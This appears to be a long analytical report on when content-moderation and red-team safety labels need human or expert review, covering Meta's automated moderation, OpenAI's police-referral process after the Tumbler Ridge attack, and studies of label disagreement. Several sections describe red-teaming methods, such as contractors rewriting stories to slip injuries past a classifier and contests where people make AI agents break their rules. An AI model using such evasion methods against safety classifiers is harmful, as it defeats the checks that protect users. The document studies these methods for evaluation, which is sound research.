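Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announced a much larger change. More advanced models would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and moderation in areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, and Meta would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the models caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to let AI lead only where it consistently beat existing methods in every test. People would still make the final decision on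 appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police.

Meta planned to raise the share of human reviews taken over by AI from about half to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the plan was mainly meant to help pay for Meta's AI investment, but Meta denies this. The models trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may have inherited mistakes like the one in the Kishida case.

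Meta's main evidence for the change is that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). These figures come from internal tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

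An average can also improve while the hardest decisions get worse. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 posts are routine and 100 depend on nuance. The error rates here are invented to match a 13% improvement:

| Who reviews | Mistakes on 900 routine posts | Mistakes on 100 nuanced posts | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 45 (5%) | 15 (15%) | 60 |
| A model reviews everything | 27 (3%) | 25 (25%) | 52 |
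| A model reviews routine posts, people the rest | 27 (3%) | 15 (15%) | 42 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall, but two-thirds more on nuanced posts. Having people review those posts would cut total mistakes by 30%, as long as the system can identify them and enough reviewers remain.

Meta employees doubt that enough people remain. In interviews with the *Guardian* that Harrison Dupré summarises, they described models that miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have half their former staff. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a "highly nuanced case". This is compatible with Meta's figures, because the models could be better on average and worse on the cases that employees hear about. However, anonymous staff who are losing colleagues may see an unrepresentative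 share of failures, and Meta has an interest in publishing its best averages.

Outside groups' counts of mistakes have similar limits. Repro Uncensored, which monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to press reports cited by Infobae. Across all the platforms it monitors, 296 cases had a reported appeal, and 98 of those had a documented reply. The group can record only what people report to it, and a recorded incident is not necessarily a mistake or a decision made by AI.

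The Oversight Board's leaders welcomed the potential benefits of Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals, better coverage of neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results. In June 2026 the Board also recommended human review of difficult appeals over disabled accounts.

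Automation makes some of Meta's usual checks harder to interpret. Before a new classifier acts on posts, the company logs what the classifier would have done and has people check a sample. After launch, engineers watch how often appeals succeed. If fewer appeals reach someone able to reverse a decision, the success rate can fall even if the classifier has not improved.

Estimates of how much harmful content remains can change in the same way. Late in 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and said AI would help with this measurement in its next reports. In the following report, the Facebook figure fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The models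 may well have done so, but a change in who labels the samples could also explain part of the drop.

A fault in an automated tier can also affect many people before anyone notices it. For a brief period in late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Social platforms mostly decide what to do with a post or an account. A chatbot company that detects signs of violence also has to decide whether to report a person to the police, and restoring the person's account would not undo a report.

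In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy.

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the police. Leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported that the threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not refer it to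 the police.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, according to the police, and then attacked a nearby school. The attacks killed eight people, including a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 to 13, and injured 27. She then killed herself. After the attack, OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police what it knew. Once the police had released her name, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April.

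The first tier worked in this case, flagging the account eight months before the attack. The dispute arose among the people who reviewed it. O'Leary does not describe their training in the letter, but writes that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help to assess difficult cases, which suggests that these experts were not regularly involved in such decisions in June 2025. The leaders who settled the dispute had the authority to decide what the threshold meant, but it is not publicly known whether they or their advisers had experience in assessing threats of violence.

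Even a specialist reviewer at OpenAI probably could not have seen the user's history of mental health contacts with the police. A referral would have let officers consider the chats and that history together. It might have led them to intervene, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

### OpenAI's new referral process

OpenAI's earlier public account of its process was short. Automated tools flagged conversations in which someone planned to hurt others, and human reviewers could report an imminent threat to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The version in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, has more steps:

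1. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or send the case for more detailed review.
3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
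4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The last step uses nearly the same words as the June 2025 threshold, but OpenAI now interprets them more broadly. A case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. This matters because a person planning an attack has little reason to explain the whole plan to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria.

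That admission doesn't settle whether anyone misapplied the old criteria. The leaders may have applied the rule correctly, much as Meta's reviewers followed their instructions on the Kishida reply, even if the reviewers who wanted a referral were right about the danger. If so, adding a clinician might have changed nothing, because the old rule would still have required evidence of imminent planning.

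OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months" before O'Leary wrote in late February 2026, so at least some of this work probably came before the attack. A lower threshold helps with an old case only if somebody reviews that case again. Canada later asked OpenAI to re-examine accounts it had flagged, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Any company that lowers a threshold for grave harm could re-examine its old cases without being asked, starting with those on which its reviewers had disagreed.

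### Missed threats and false alarms

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company believes these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not disclose how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries the referrals concerned, how many cases reviewers had considered, or how many referrals led to charges. The total therefore shows that OpenAI now refers users fairly regularly, but it does not show whether OpenAI refers the right users.

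One referral concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers with ChatGPT over two months. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, without the chatbot's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man. The chatbot's replies might show whether the exchange was a plan, a fantasy or a story.

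Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects OpenAI's stricter reporting to catch more innocent people. He told CityNews that automatic reports of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed a child in the bath, and that no-fly lists had barred travellers who then struggled to get their names removed. Users also lose some privacy when reviewers read their conversations, even if no referral follows. That may deter people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have directed to help.

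The number of false alarms can be large because so few people who talk about violence go on to commit it. Suppose that a company's software flags 100,000 users in a year, of whom 10 would carry out an attack:

| | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Other users referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Looser threshold | 8 | 2 | 500 |
| Looser threshold, better reviewers | 8 | 2 | 250 |

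Loosening the threshold identifies three more attackers and refers 400 more people who were never going to attack anyone, or about 133 for each attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the people referred. A brief visit from an officer trained in mental health is a small harm compared with a mass shooting, but jailing 133 people for weeks is a much larger harm. Police responses differ, so the same threshold can be reasonable in one country and harmful in another.

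Experts are most useful if, as the last row assumes, they can better distinguish harmless users from dangerous ones. Changing the threshold only trades missed threats against false alarms, whereas better judgment can reduce both. OpenAI has not published evidence on how much its mental health and behavioural experts improve these decisions or how often they agree.

### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

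The Tumbler Ridge decision looks much worse now than it could have in June 2025, because the outcome is now known. Suppose the reviewers had correctly estimated that one in 1,000 users with similar conversations would attack somebody, and had referred none of them. About one case in every 1,000 would then end in an attack, and that case would look like an obvious failure even though the evidence in it was no stronger than in the other 999. Its outcome alone could not show that the estimate was wrong or that the referral threshold was too high.

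A fairer test would mix the user's conversations with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, hide the outcomes, and ask independent specialists which users they would have referred. Outsiders could not run this test at the time of O'Leary's letter because OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked for more clarity on how reviewers decide, how the company applies its thresholds and how it weighs privacy against safety.

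Some criticisms of the process do not depend on hindsight. The employees disagreed before the attack, so OpenAI already knew that the case was close to its threshold. It could also have foreseen that a user might hide the details of a plan and that a banned user might come back. Rules to send disputed threats to a specialist and to watch for new accounts after serious bans would have been sensible even if this user had never hurt anybody.

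Successful referrals are just as hard to judge from their outcomes. If the police speak to someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat. If OpenAI decides against a referral, it will usually learn of a mistake only if the violence becomes public. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including the number of referrals in each country or the number of accounts it bans.

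## Expert review of disputed labels in red-team data

Red-team data contains far more hard cases than ordinary traffic. A red-teamer keeps changing an item until the classifier gets it wrong, so the finished item falls where the classifier, and often the written rule, is weakest. Someone then has to decide whether the attack worked by judging whether the model's output was harmful.

### What counts as a successful attack

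Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges from published red-teaming studies on the same 1,040 responses, which came from two older Llama models under attack. The first author labelled every response by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The judges all agreed that 918 responses were not successful attacks and that 10 were. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

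An expert who read only the 112 disputed responses, 11% of the total, would therefore have seen most of the harm. Few successes can have been among the 918, because one of the judges, Llama Guard 3, missed only three in all. Escalating only the responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged would have given the expert fewer to read, since it flagged 65, including 45 of the 48 successes. But nobody could have known this without the human labels, and another of the eight judges, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed 35 successes.

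Some of these disagreements are mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb. Others arise because judges define a successful attack differently. One judge counts any response without a refusal phrase, while another checks whether the text itself is unsafe. Red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were also unsure whether a response was harmful as soon as the model engaged with a harmful request, or only if it gave accurate, usable information.

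The way a study labels harm can change its conclusion. By the human labels, the two Llama models were about equally vulnerable (4.2% and 5.0% of attacks succeeded). With one judge, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, and with another they were 3.5% and 7.7%. Yet Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Their own labels come from one person applying one guideline, so a second annotator might have labeled some responses differently.

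People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded when they have no detailed rule for judging it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, three reviewers rated 1,000 attacks by how far the attacker had made the model "say something bad". Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

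### Redwood's injury classifier

In the same year, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a project with a much narrower rule and a procedure for settling disputes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a filter that would almost never let through a sentence describing an injury. They chose a simple task so that people without special training could recognise a failure. A language model added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. A smaller model scored how likely the new sentence was to describe somebody being injured, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold.

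Even this rule needed a page of clarification. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had to begin before the sentence ended. Illness and death also counted as injuries.

Each snippet consisted of the three sentences and the new one. More than 100 people labelled the snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most were contractors. They first had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets, and staff audited some of their later work. For each snippet they answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", without knowing where it came from.

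Contractors also attacked the classifier by writing or editing snippets that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. Ziegler and colleagues trained new versions on the results, which made failures harder to find. Contractors using editing software needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure in the final version, compared with 13 minutes for the original.

The training and test data had different labelling procedures:

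| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per snippet | One for 89% of snippets, at least two for the rest | Two |
| If labellers disagreed | Staff label if there was one, otherwise the most common label; in a tie, the more injurious label | A more trusted auditor decided |
| "Unsure" | Counted as injurious | Not available for ordinary snippets |

On the ordinary test data, the two labellers disagreed on 391 of 100,033 snippets, or 0.391%. On the adversarial data, which contractors had written to fool the classifier, they disagreed on 351 snippets, or 10.2%. Labelling a second time therefore found about one dispute in every 256 ordinary snippets and one in every ten adversarial ones. A project that can't label everything twice should use its second labels on the adversarial items.

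This gap is partly because ordinary stories contain few injuries, and most harmless sentences are obviously harmless. Only 2.4% of the ordinary test snippets were injurious, compared with 84% of the adversarial rewrites used for testing. Kappa corrects for this difference. If each labeller answered "Yes" about as often as the final labels did, kappa was about 0.92 on the ordinary snippets. If the 84% also holds for the snippets behind the 10.2% figure, kappa there was about 0.62, so adversarial snippets were harder to label even after this correction.

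The ordinary figure may also be too low. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, that test set had no "Unsure" option, so labellers in doubt had to guess. If both guessed the same way, the auditor never saw the snippet.

Some of the disputes on adversarial data probably came from ambiguous cases rather than careless labeling. Contractors tended to write borderline examples, especially against the more robust classifiers. In a sample of ten failures of the original classifier, the worst was a line of dialogue revealing that a character had only one hand left. In a similar sample for the final classifier, the worst was set in the afterlife, where a character sees that her father is there too, implying that he has died. Contractors had to find something that the classifier would pass but that still counted as an injury, and borderline examples were an easy way to do this. Clear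 failures still existed, since Redwood's researchers found more direct injuries when they attacked the classifier themselves. Still, as a classifier improves, auditors will probably spend more time deciding what the rule means and less time correcting careless labels.

Settling ties in favour of injury was sensible for training because the filter could reject about a quarter of harmless sentences without making the stories noticeably worse. The same tie rule would have distorted the test data by adding doubtful injuries to the set Ziegler and colleagues used to measure misses. Giving staff labels priority is harder to assess. Staff presumably understood the labelling rule best, but one mistaken staff label could override several correct ones.

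Training snippets labelled by only one person could not produce a disagreement. If labellers' mistakes were independent, disagreement on 0.391% of snippets means each labeller was wrong on about 0.2%. At that rate, about 300 of the roughly 148,000 snippets with one label would be wrong. The true number was probably higher, because Redwood selected its initial training stories to contain more injuries. The test labels were better, but the classifiers missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, so a single ruling by the auditor could have changed which classifier looked best.

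### Models label first and experts check a sample

Redwood's test set took more than 200,000 human labels. A recent Chinese benchmark gives most of that work to language models. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), four models answer 9,415 risky questions each, which makes 37,660 answers. Most of the questions disguise the risk in some way. Three strong models then judge each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed, and the next step depends on how far they agree:

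| Verdicts of the three judges | Provisional label | Share that experts inspect |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The shared verdict | 20%, chosen at random |
| Two against one | A fourth model's verdict | 40% |
| All different | A fourth model's verdict | 80% |

Three safety experts independently label each inspected answer, then compare their labels and discuss any disagreements. Their final label replaces the models' label.

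The 20% sample is the only human check on answers that all three judges labelled alike. If the judges agreed on 30,000 answers and the experts corrected 60 of the 6,000 they inspected, about 240 similar mistakes would remain among the other 24,000. The developers could use that estimate to decide whether to pay for more reviews. Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers fell into each row of the table or how often the experts changed a label, so readers can't make this estimate for the benchmark. They acknowledge that their procedure can miss mistakes that the model judges share.

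In this design, the fourth model also makes the final decision on 60% of the two-to-one splits, whereas Redwood's auditor ruled on every disputed test item. This may be a reasonable way to reduce expert review if the fourth model is usually right, but confirming that would require comparing its decisions with the experts'.

In the finished dataset, 465 answers are still labeled "disputed". All of them are answers to disguised questions, and none are among the 2,152 answers to plain questions. Two of the 21 kinds of disguise, both involving coded text, account for 365 of the disputed answers. A tool that decodes the text might settle more of those cases than another expert would.

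In other cases, anyone can understand the answer, and the verdict depends on the policy. One model correctly translated a sentence that praises smoking as a pleasure and dismisses talk of its dangers. The benchmark labels this answer unsafe because it repeats a harmful message without a warning. Of the two guard models that judged it, one rated it unsafe and the other rated it safe. A doctor could confirm that smoking is dangerous, but that would not settle whether a translator is responsible for the message.

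A weaker first tier would have made this procedure much less reliable. When Yang and colleagues tested seven guard models against the finished labels, the models detected only 23% to 64% of the unsafe answers to disguised questions.

### Relabelling an existing dataset

Developers can also have existing labels reviewed. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) did this for part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmless and harmful prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and used them to score the rest, then selected prompts with an average harm probability of 35% to 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial. Six university students, who could not see the original labels, wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and then judged whether the prompt was harmful.

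The first step helps when a prompt's wording is misleading. One prompt describes a violent future and casts the model as an expert sharpshooter, but the user only wants tips on aiming in a video game. Its label is "completely safe". The written intent also shows an auditor whether two labellers understood a prompt differently or agreed on its meaning but disagreed about the harm.

The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the prompts first marked safe, but they are consistent with the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts in each group.

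These rates apply to prompts chosen for being uncertain, so they are almost certainly too high for WildGuardMix as a whole. The new labels also came from students, not experts. The students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt and agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.55), so another group would probably change many of the labels again.

Some evidence suggests that the changes improved the labels overall. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 when the written intents were added. The gains are small, but they suggest that careful generalists can improve some red-team labels before anyone needs to pay a specialist.

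### How public events settle disputes

People who submit items to a public red-teaming event care about the verdict, because a successful attack earns money. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe in *To Err is AI* how they handled this at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A report had to show that the model did not behave as its documentation said it would. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

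A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, decided which reports to accept. It reviewed them in layers, starting with checks that took little effort and reading in full only the reports that passed. The panel returned most reports at the first stage, usually because they showed a single failure of a known kind and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. Volunteer ombudspeople advocated for participants in discussions with the panel and helped them improve their reports.

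Some disputes were about whether a response was harmful, which could depend on why the user wanted it. Some material was also illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Other disputes led the panel to change the rules. On the first day, it added $50 awards for interesting single failures alongside the $500 awards for systematic ones. So many people then submitted similar attacks on the model's safeguards that the panel stopped awarding $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated by the rejections and then by the rule change, but after several talks with the panel he produced systematic evidence and won a total of $2,350.

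This procedure let participants contest a decision and supply better evidence, which a labeller with a fixed item cannot do, but it took a lot of conversation for 200 reports. The panel included the developer's own staff, who had to judge claims against their own model. The ombudspeople could argue with them but did not replace them. Because the criteria changed halfway, two similar reports could get different verdicts depending on when they arrived, so the accepted reports would make a poor test set without another review.

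*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a spring 2025 contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and government experts ruled on appeals that needed detailed review. More than 62,000 attempts counted as successes.

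A contestant wants the verdict to be "harmful", unlike a user appealing against the removal of a post. Contestants will therefore challenge many wrong rejections, but they have no reason to report undeserved successes. Anyone who uses the winning attacks as data needs a separate check for false positives. The organisers checked for them by filtering the attacks with a stricter automated judge before selecting 4,700 for a benchmark.

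### When a label needs a subject specialist

Redwood's contractors needed no special training to recognise an injury in a story, such as a broken arm. Responses about explosives and illegal drugs were harder to judge, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers understood weapons or chemistry well enough to do it. The researchers suggested asking specialist organisations to do the red-teaming, or letting crowdworkers mark an attack as needing an expert.

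Like an "unsure" button, such a mark depends on workers noticing what they don't know. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters who don't know enough about nuclear reactors or software exploits may give a rating anyway, and that rating can depend on the prompt's wording. In the paper's analysis, prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received ratings up to 100 points apart. The paper proposes giving raters such pairs and comparing their ratings with an expert's. A developer could use the results to find whole subjects that need a specialist, without relying on each rater to ask for help.

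How often a specialist is needed also depends on the labeling rule. Wan and colleagues counted a response about weapons or hacking as a success if the model supplied steps, even if the steps would not work. A reviewer doesn't need to be a chemist to apply that rule. It is usually good enough for training a model to refuse, because the developer wants a refusal whether or not the instructions are sound. But a test that uses it can't show whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, because instructions that don't work also count as successes. Finding that out requires a specialist who can judge whether the steps are correct and complete.

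The knowledge required differs by subject. An annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, as Wan and colleagues note. Biological and chemical instructions are harder to judge because a safety team can't simply try them out, so it relies on a specialist's judgment. With medical advice, it can take a clinician to tell whether the model did anything wrong at all, because a dangerous dose and a safe one look equally helpful to a lay reader, and the response may contain no refusal or alarming word to prompt a second look.

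To save specialists' time, generalists can first separate refusals from answers that give some help. Software that only looks for refusal phrases is too crude for this. In the test of eight judges, it would have sent 68 of the 1,040 responses to specialists but missed seven of the 48 successful attacks, because those seven responses contained a refusal phrase as well as harmful material. A person or a stronger model would have to read each response to the end.

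Reviewers may also need expertise in a language. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming challenge across the Asia-Pacific region in which separate annotators had to verify every participant's judgment of harm. *Red Teaming Challenge* (IMDA, 2025) describes this as slow and labour-intensive, partly because the annotators had to be proficient in both English and a regional language. Some items may need both a subject expert and a language expert, since a biologist who reads only English could not judge an answer in Thai.

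At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues had legal experts on hand, and panellists used reference tools and their own scientific training to check whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous or illegal substance. They doubt this would be enough for a more widely used model, whose users would report a greater variety of problems. They advise a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Generalists could then check whether the model refuses, without having to assess its answers. The panel took the first of these steps during the event, when it changed the documentation to rule out legal advice after a participant showed that OLMo readily gave it and that some of it was wrong. A developer that wants to serve lawyers, doctors or biologists can't avoid the need for expert review this way, because it has to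 know which of the model's answers are safe.

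## How much expert review reduces error

Escalation is useful only if experts are right more often than the first tier. Testing this requires a label more reliable than the expert's own, which usually doesn't exist for harmful content. Most studies therefore treat the expert's label as the truth, so they count every disagreement with the first tier as an error that expert review would remove. Medicine sometimes has a better standard, because a later diagnosis can prove a doctor wrong.

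### Expert and non-expert labels on harmful content

For *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and had crowd workers label the same tweets. The activists found hate speech in 15% of the tweets, while the crowd's majority vote found it in 26%. Agreement between the two (kappa) was only 0.34, but it was 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers all agreed, so Waseem suggested that experts should mainly review tweets that crowd workers disagree on.

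Classifiers trained and tested on the activists' labels also did better than those trained and tested on the crowd's, with F1 scores of 91.2 and 83.9. But the paper's baseline scores, 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowd's, match those of a classifier that calls every tweet "neither". Nearly all of the seven-point advantage may therefore come from the activists choosing "neither" more often, which doesn't make their labels more accurate. The activists could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd never saw those tweets, so the comparison leaves out some of the cases that would most need an expert.

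A recent study kept the expert blind to the earlier labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. At least three people labelled each comment in the test set, and an outside expert then relabelled 120 of these comments:

| Crowd's verdict | Comments | Expert differed from the majority |
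|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 3 (4%) |
| Split | 39 | 11 (28%) |

If the expert was always right, reviewing only the split comments would have cut the majority's error rate from 11.7% to 2.5%. Each correction would have taken three to four reviews, compared with 27 among the unanimous comments. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement is a good trigger for escalation.

The expert disagreed with the crowd majority on 28% of the comments that split the workers two to one. This is limited evidence that the expert was right, because one in three workers also disagreed with the majority on those comments. The expert could have been correcting mistakes or just adding another opinion. The expert's notes suggest that some of the changes were real corrections, since several comments argued for restricting immigration without insulting immigrants, and the rule counts only hostility toward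 the people themselves.

The expert disagreed more often with Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, on 29 of the 120 comments. In 26 of these, the model had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. Reviewing only the 59 comments the model flagged would have found almost all the disagreements.

Asking better questions can also make some expert review unnecessary. In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked crowd workers a single broad question, and chance-corrected agreement among the workers was only 0.175. In the next pilot, they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and agreement rose to 0.49.

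Training in the rule may explain much of the gap between experts and amateurs in *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025). Its "domain experts" were ten communication and digital media students, who judged 78% of 19,422 YouTube videos harmful. The crowd, by majority vote, judged 65% harmful, and GPT-4-Turbo, an older language model, 54%. Measured against the students' labels, which Jo and Wojcieszak took as the truth, the crowd's labels had an AUC of 52%, barely better than guessing, and the model's 70%.

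But the study's categories of harm include video game play and clickbait titles, which few people would call harmful unless someone had taught them the rule. The students had extensive training in these categories, while the crowd workers spent a median of 18 minutes on 25 videos, about 44 seconds each. An expert in this sense is someone who knows the codebook and has time to apply it, and a company could give its generalists that training and time.

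The experts in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) were the paper's own authors. If authors disagree with a crowd about a rule they study, the crowd may have made mistakes, or the written guidelines may not have conveyed what the authors meant.

### The price of each error avoided

Prices are available for professional reviewers, though not for specialists in a subject. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared Zefr's reviewers with six language models on the 1,500 videos that Bachar and colleagues later used. The videos fall into three categories that some advertisers avoid, and 823 of them are risky in this sense. The error counts below are estimates from the published precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of risky videos found):

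| Reviewer | Cost | Risky videos missed | Safe videos flagged | All errors | Extra cost of people per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $25 | 123 | 61 | 184 | $6.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 16 | 154 | 170 | $7.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 41 | 117 | 158 | $8.10 |
| People | $974 | 25 | 16 | 41 | – |

Human review costs about 65 cents a video, and Flash-Lite costs about two cents. Using people instead of Flash-Lite costs $946 more and avoids about 117 errors, or roughly $8 per error avoided. That is cheap if an error costs $50, but it is more than eight times the error cost consistent with Bachar and colleagues' results.

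Most of the errors that human reviewers avoid are false alarms. They miss only 16 fewer risky videos than Flash-Lite, at a cost of about $59 per avoided miss if no other benefit is counted. They miss slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash does, so a company that cared only about misses would have had no reason to replace that model with people, although people could still remove most of its 154 false alarms.

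The human scores are probably too high, because a senior colleague measured them by checking a sample of finished reviews, and someone who starts from an existing verdict may let a doubtful one stand. The models were scored against the reviewers' own labels. In one case, all six models correctly flagged a video featuring the fictional serial killer Dexter that the reviewer had misjudged, and only the senior colleague's check revealed the mistake.

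The models are also several generations old. If a newer model made 80 errors at the same price as Flash-Lite, replacing it with people would cost about $24 per error avoided. Human review becomes more expensive per error avoided as the first tier improves, even if reviewers' pay and accuracy stay the same.

### Eye specialists who discuss their disagreements

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger reference than one expert's opinion. It studied eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, the disease in Raghu and colleagues' work on second opinions. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in retinal disease, graded the same images.

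By the agreed grades, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. These error counts come from the published accuracy figures:

| Who grades | Missed, of 210 | False alarms, of about 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist (average) | 51 | 29 |
| One retina specialist (average) | 48 | 12 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 25 | 10 |

Replacing an ophthalmologist with a specialist more than halves the false alarms but hardly reduces the misses. Adding two more ophthalmologists avoids 17 misses but no false alarms. When misses are the greater danger, three generalists may therefore be better than one specialist, provided they don't all share the same bias.

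Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images, or 6%. It uncovered the last 25 cases of moderate or worse disease, 22 of which the majority had graded as completely healthy. Some changes corrected oversights, such as missing tiny bulges in blood vessels or mistaking specks of dust on the lens for disease. Others came from more precise definitions, which the specialists agreed on after finding that the standard ones didn't settle every case. Discussion could also help a panel of moderators correct oversights and refine its definitions.

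The agreed grades are still an imperfect standard. The specialists reopened only the images they had disagreed on, so any mistake that all three made initially remained. Krause and colleagues also scored the specialists' first grades against the agreed grades, which the specialists had helped to set. This should have favoured the specialists over the ophthalmologists, which makes the small difference in misses more striking.

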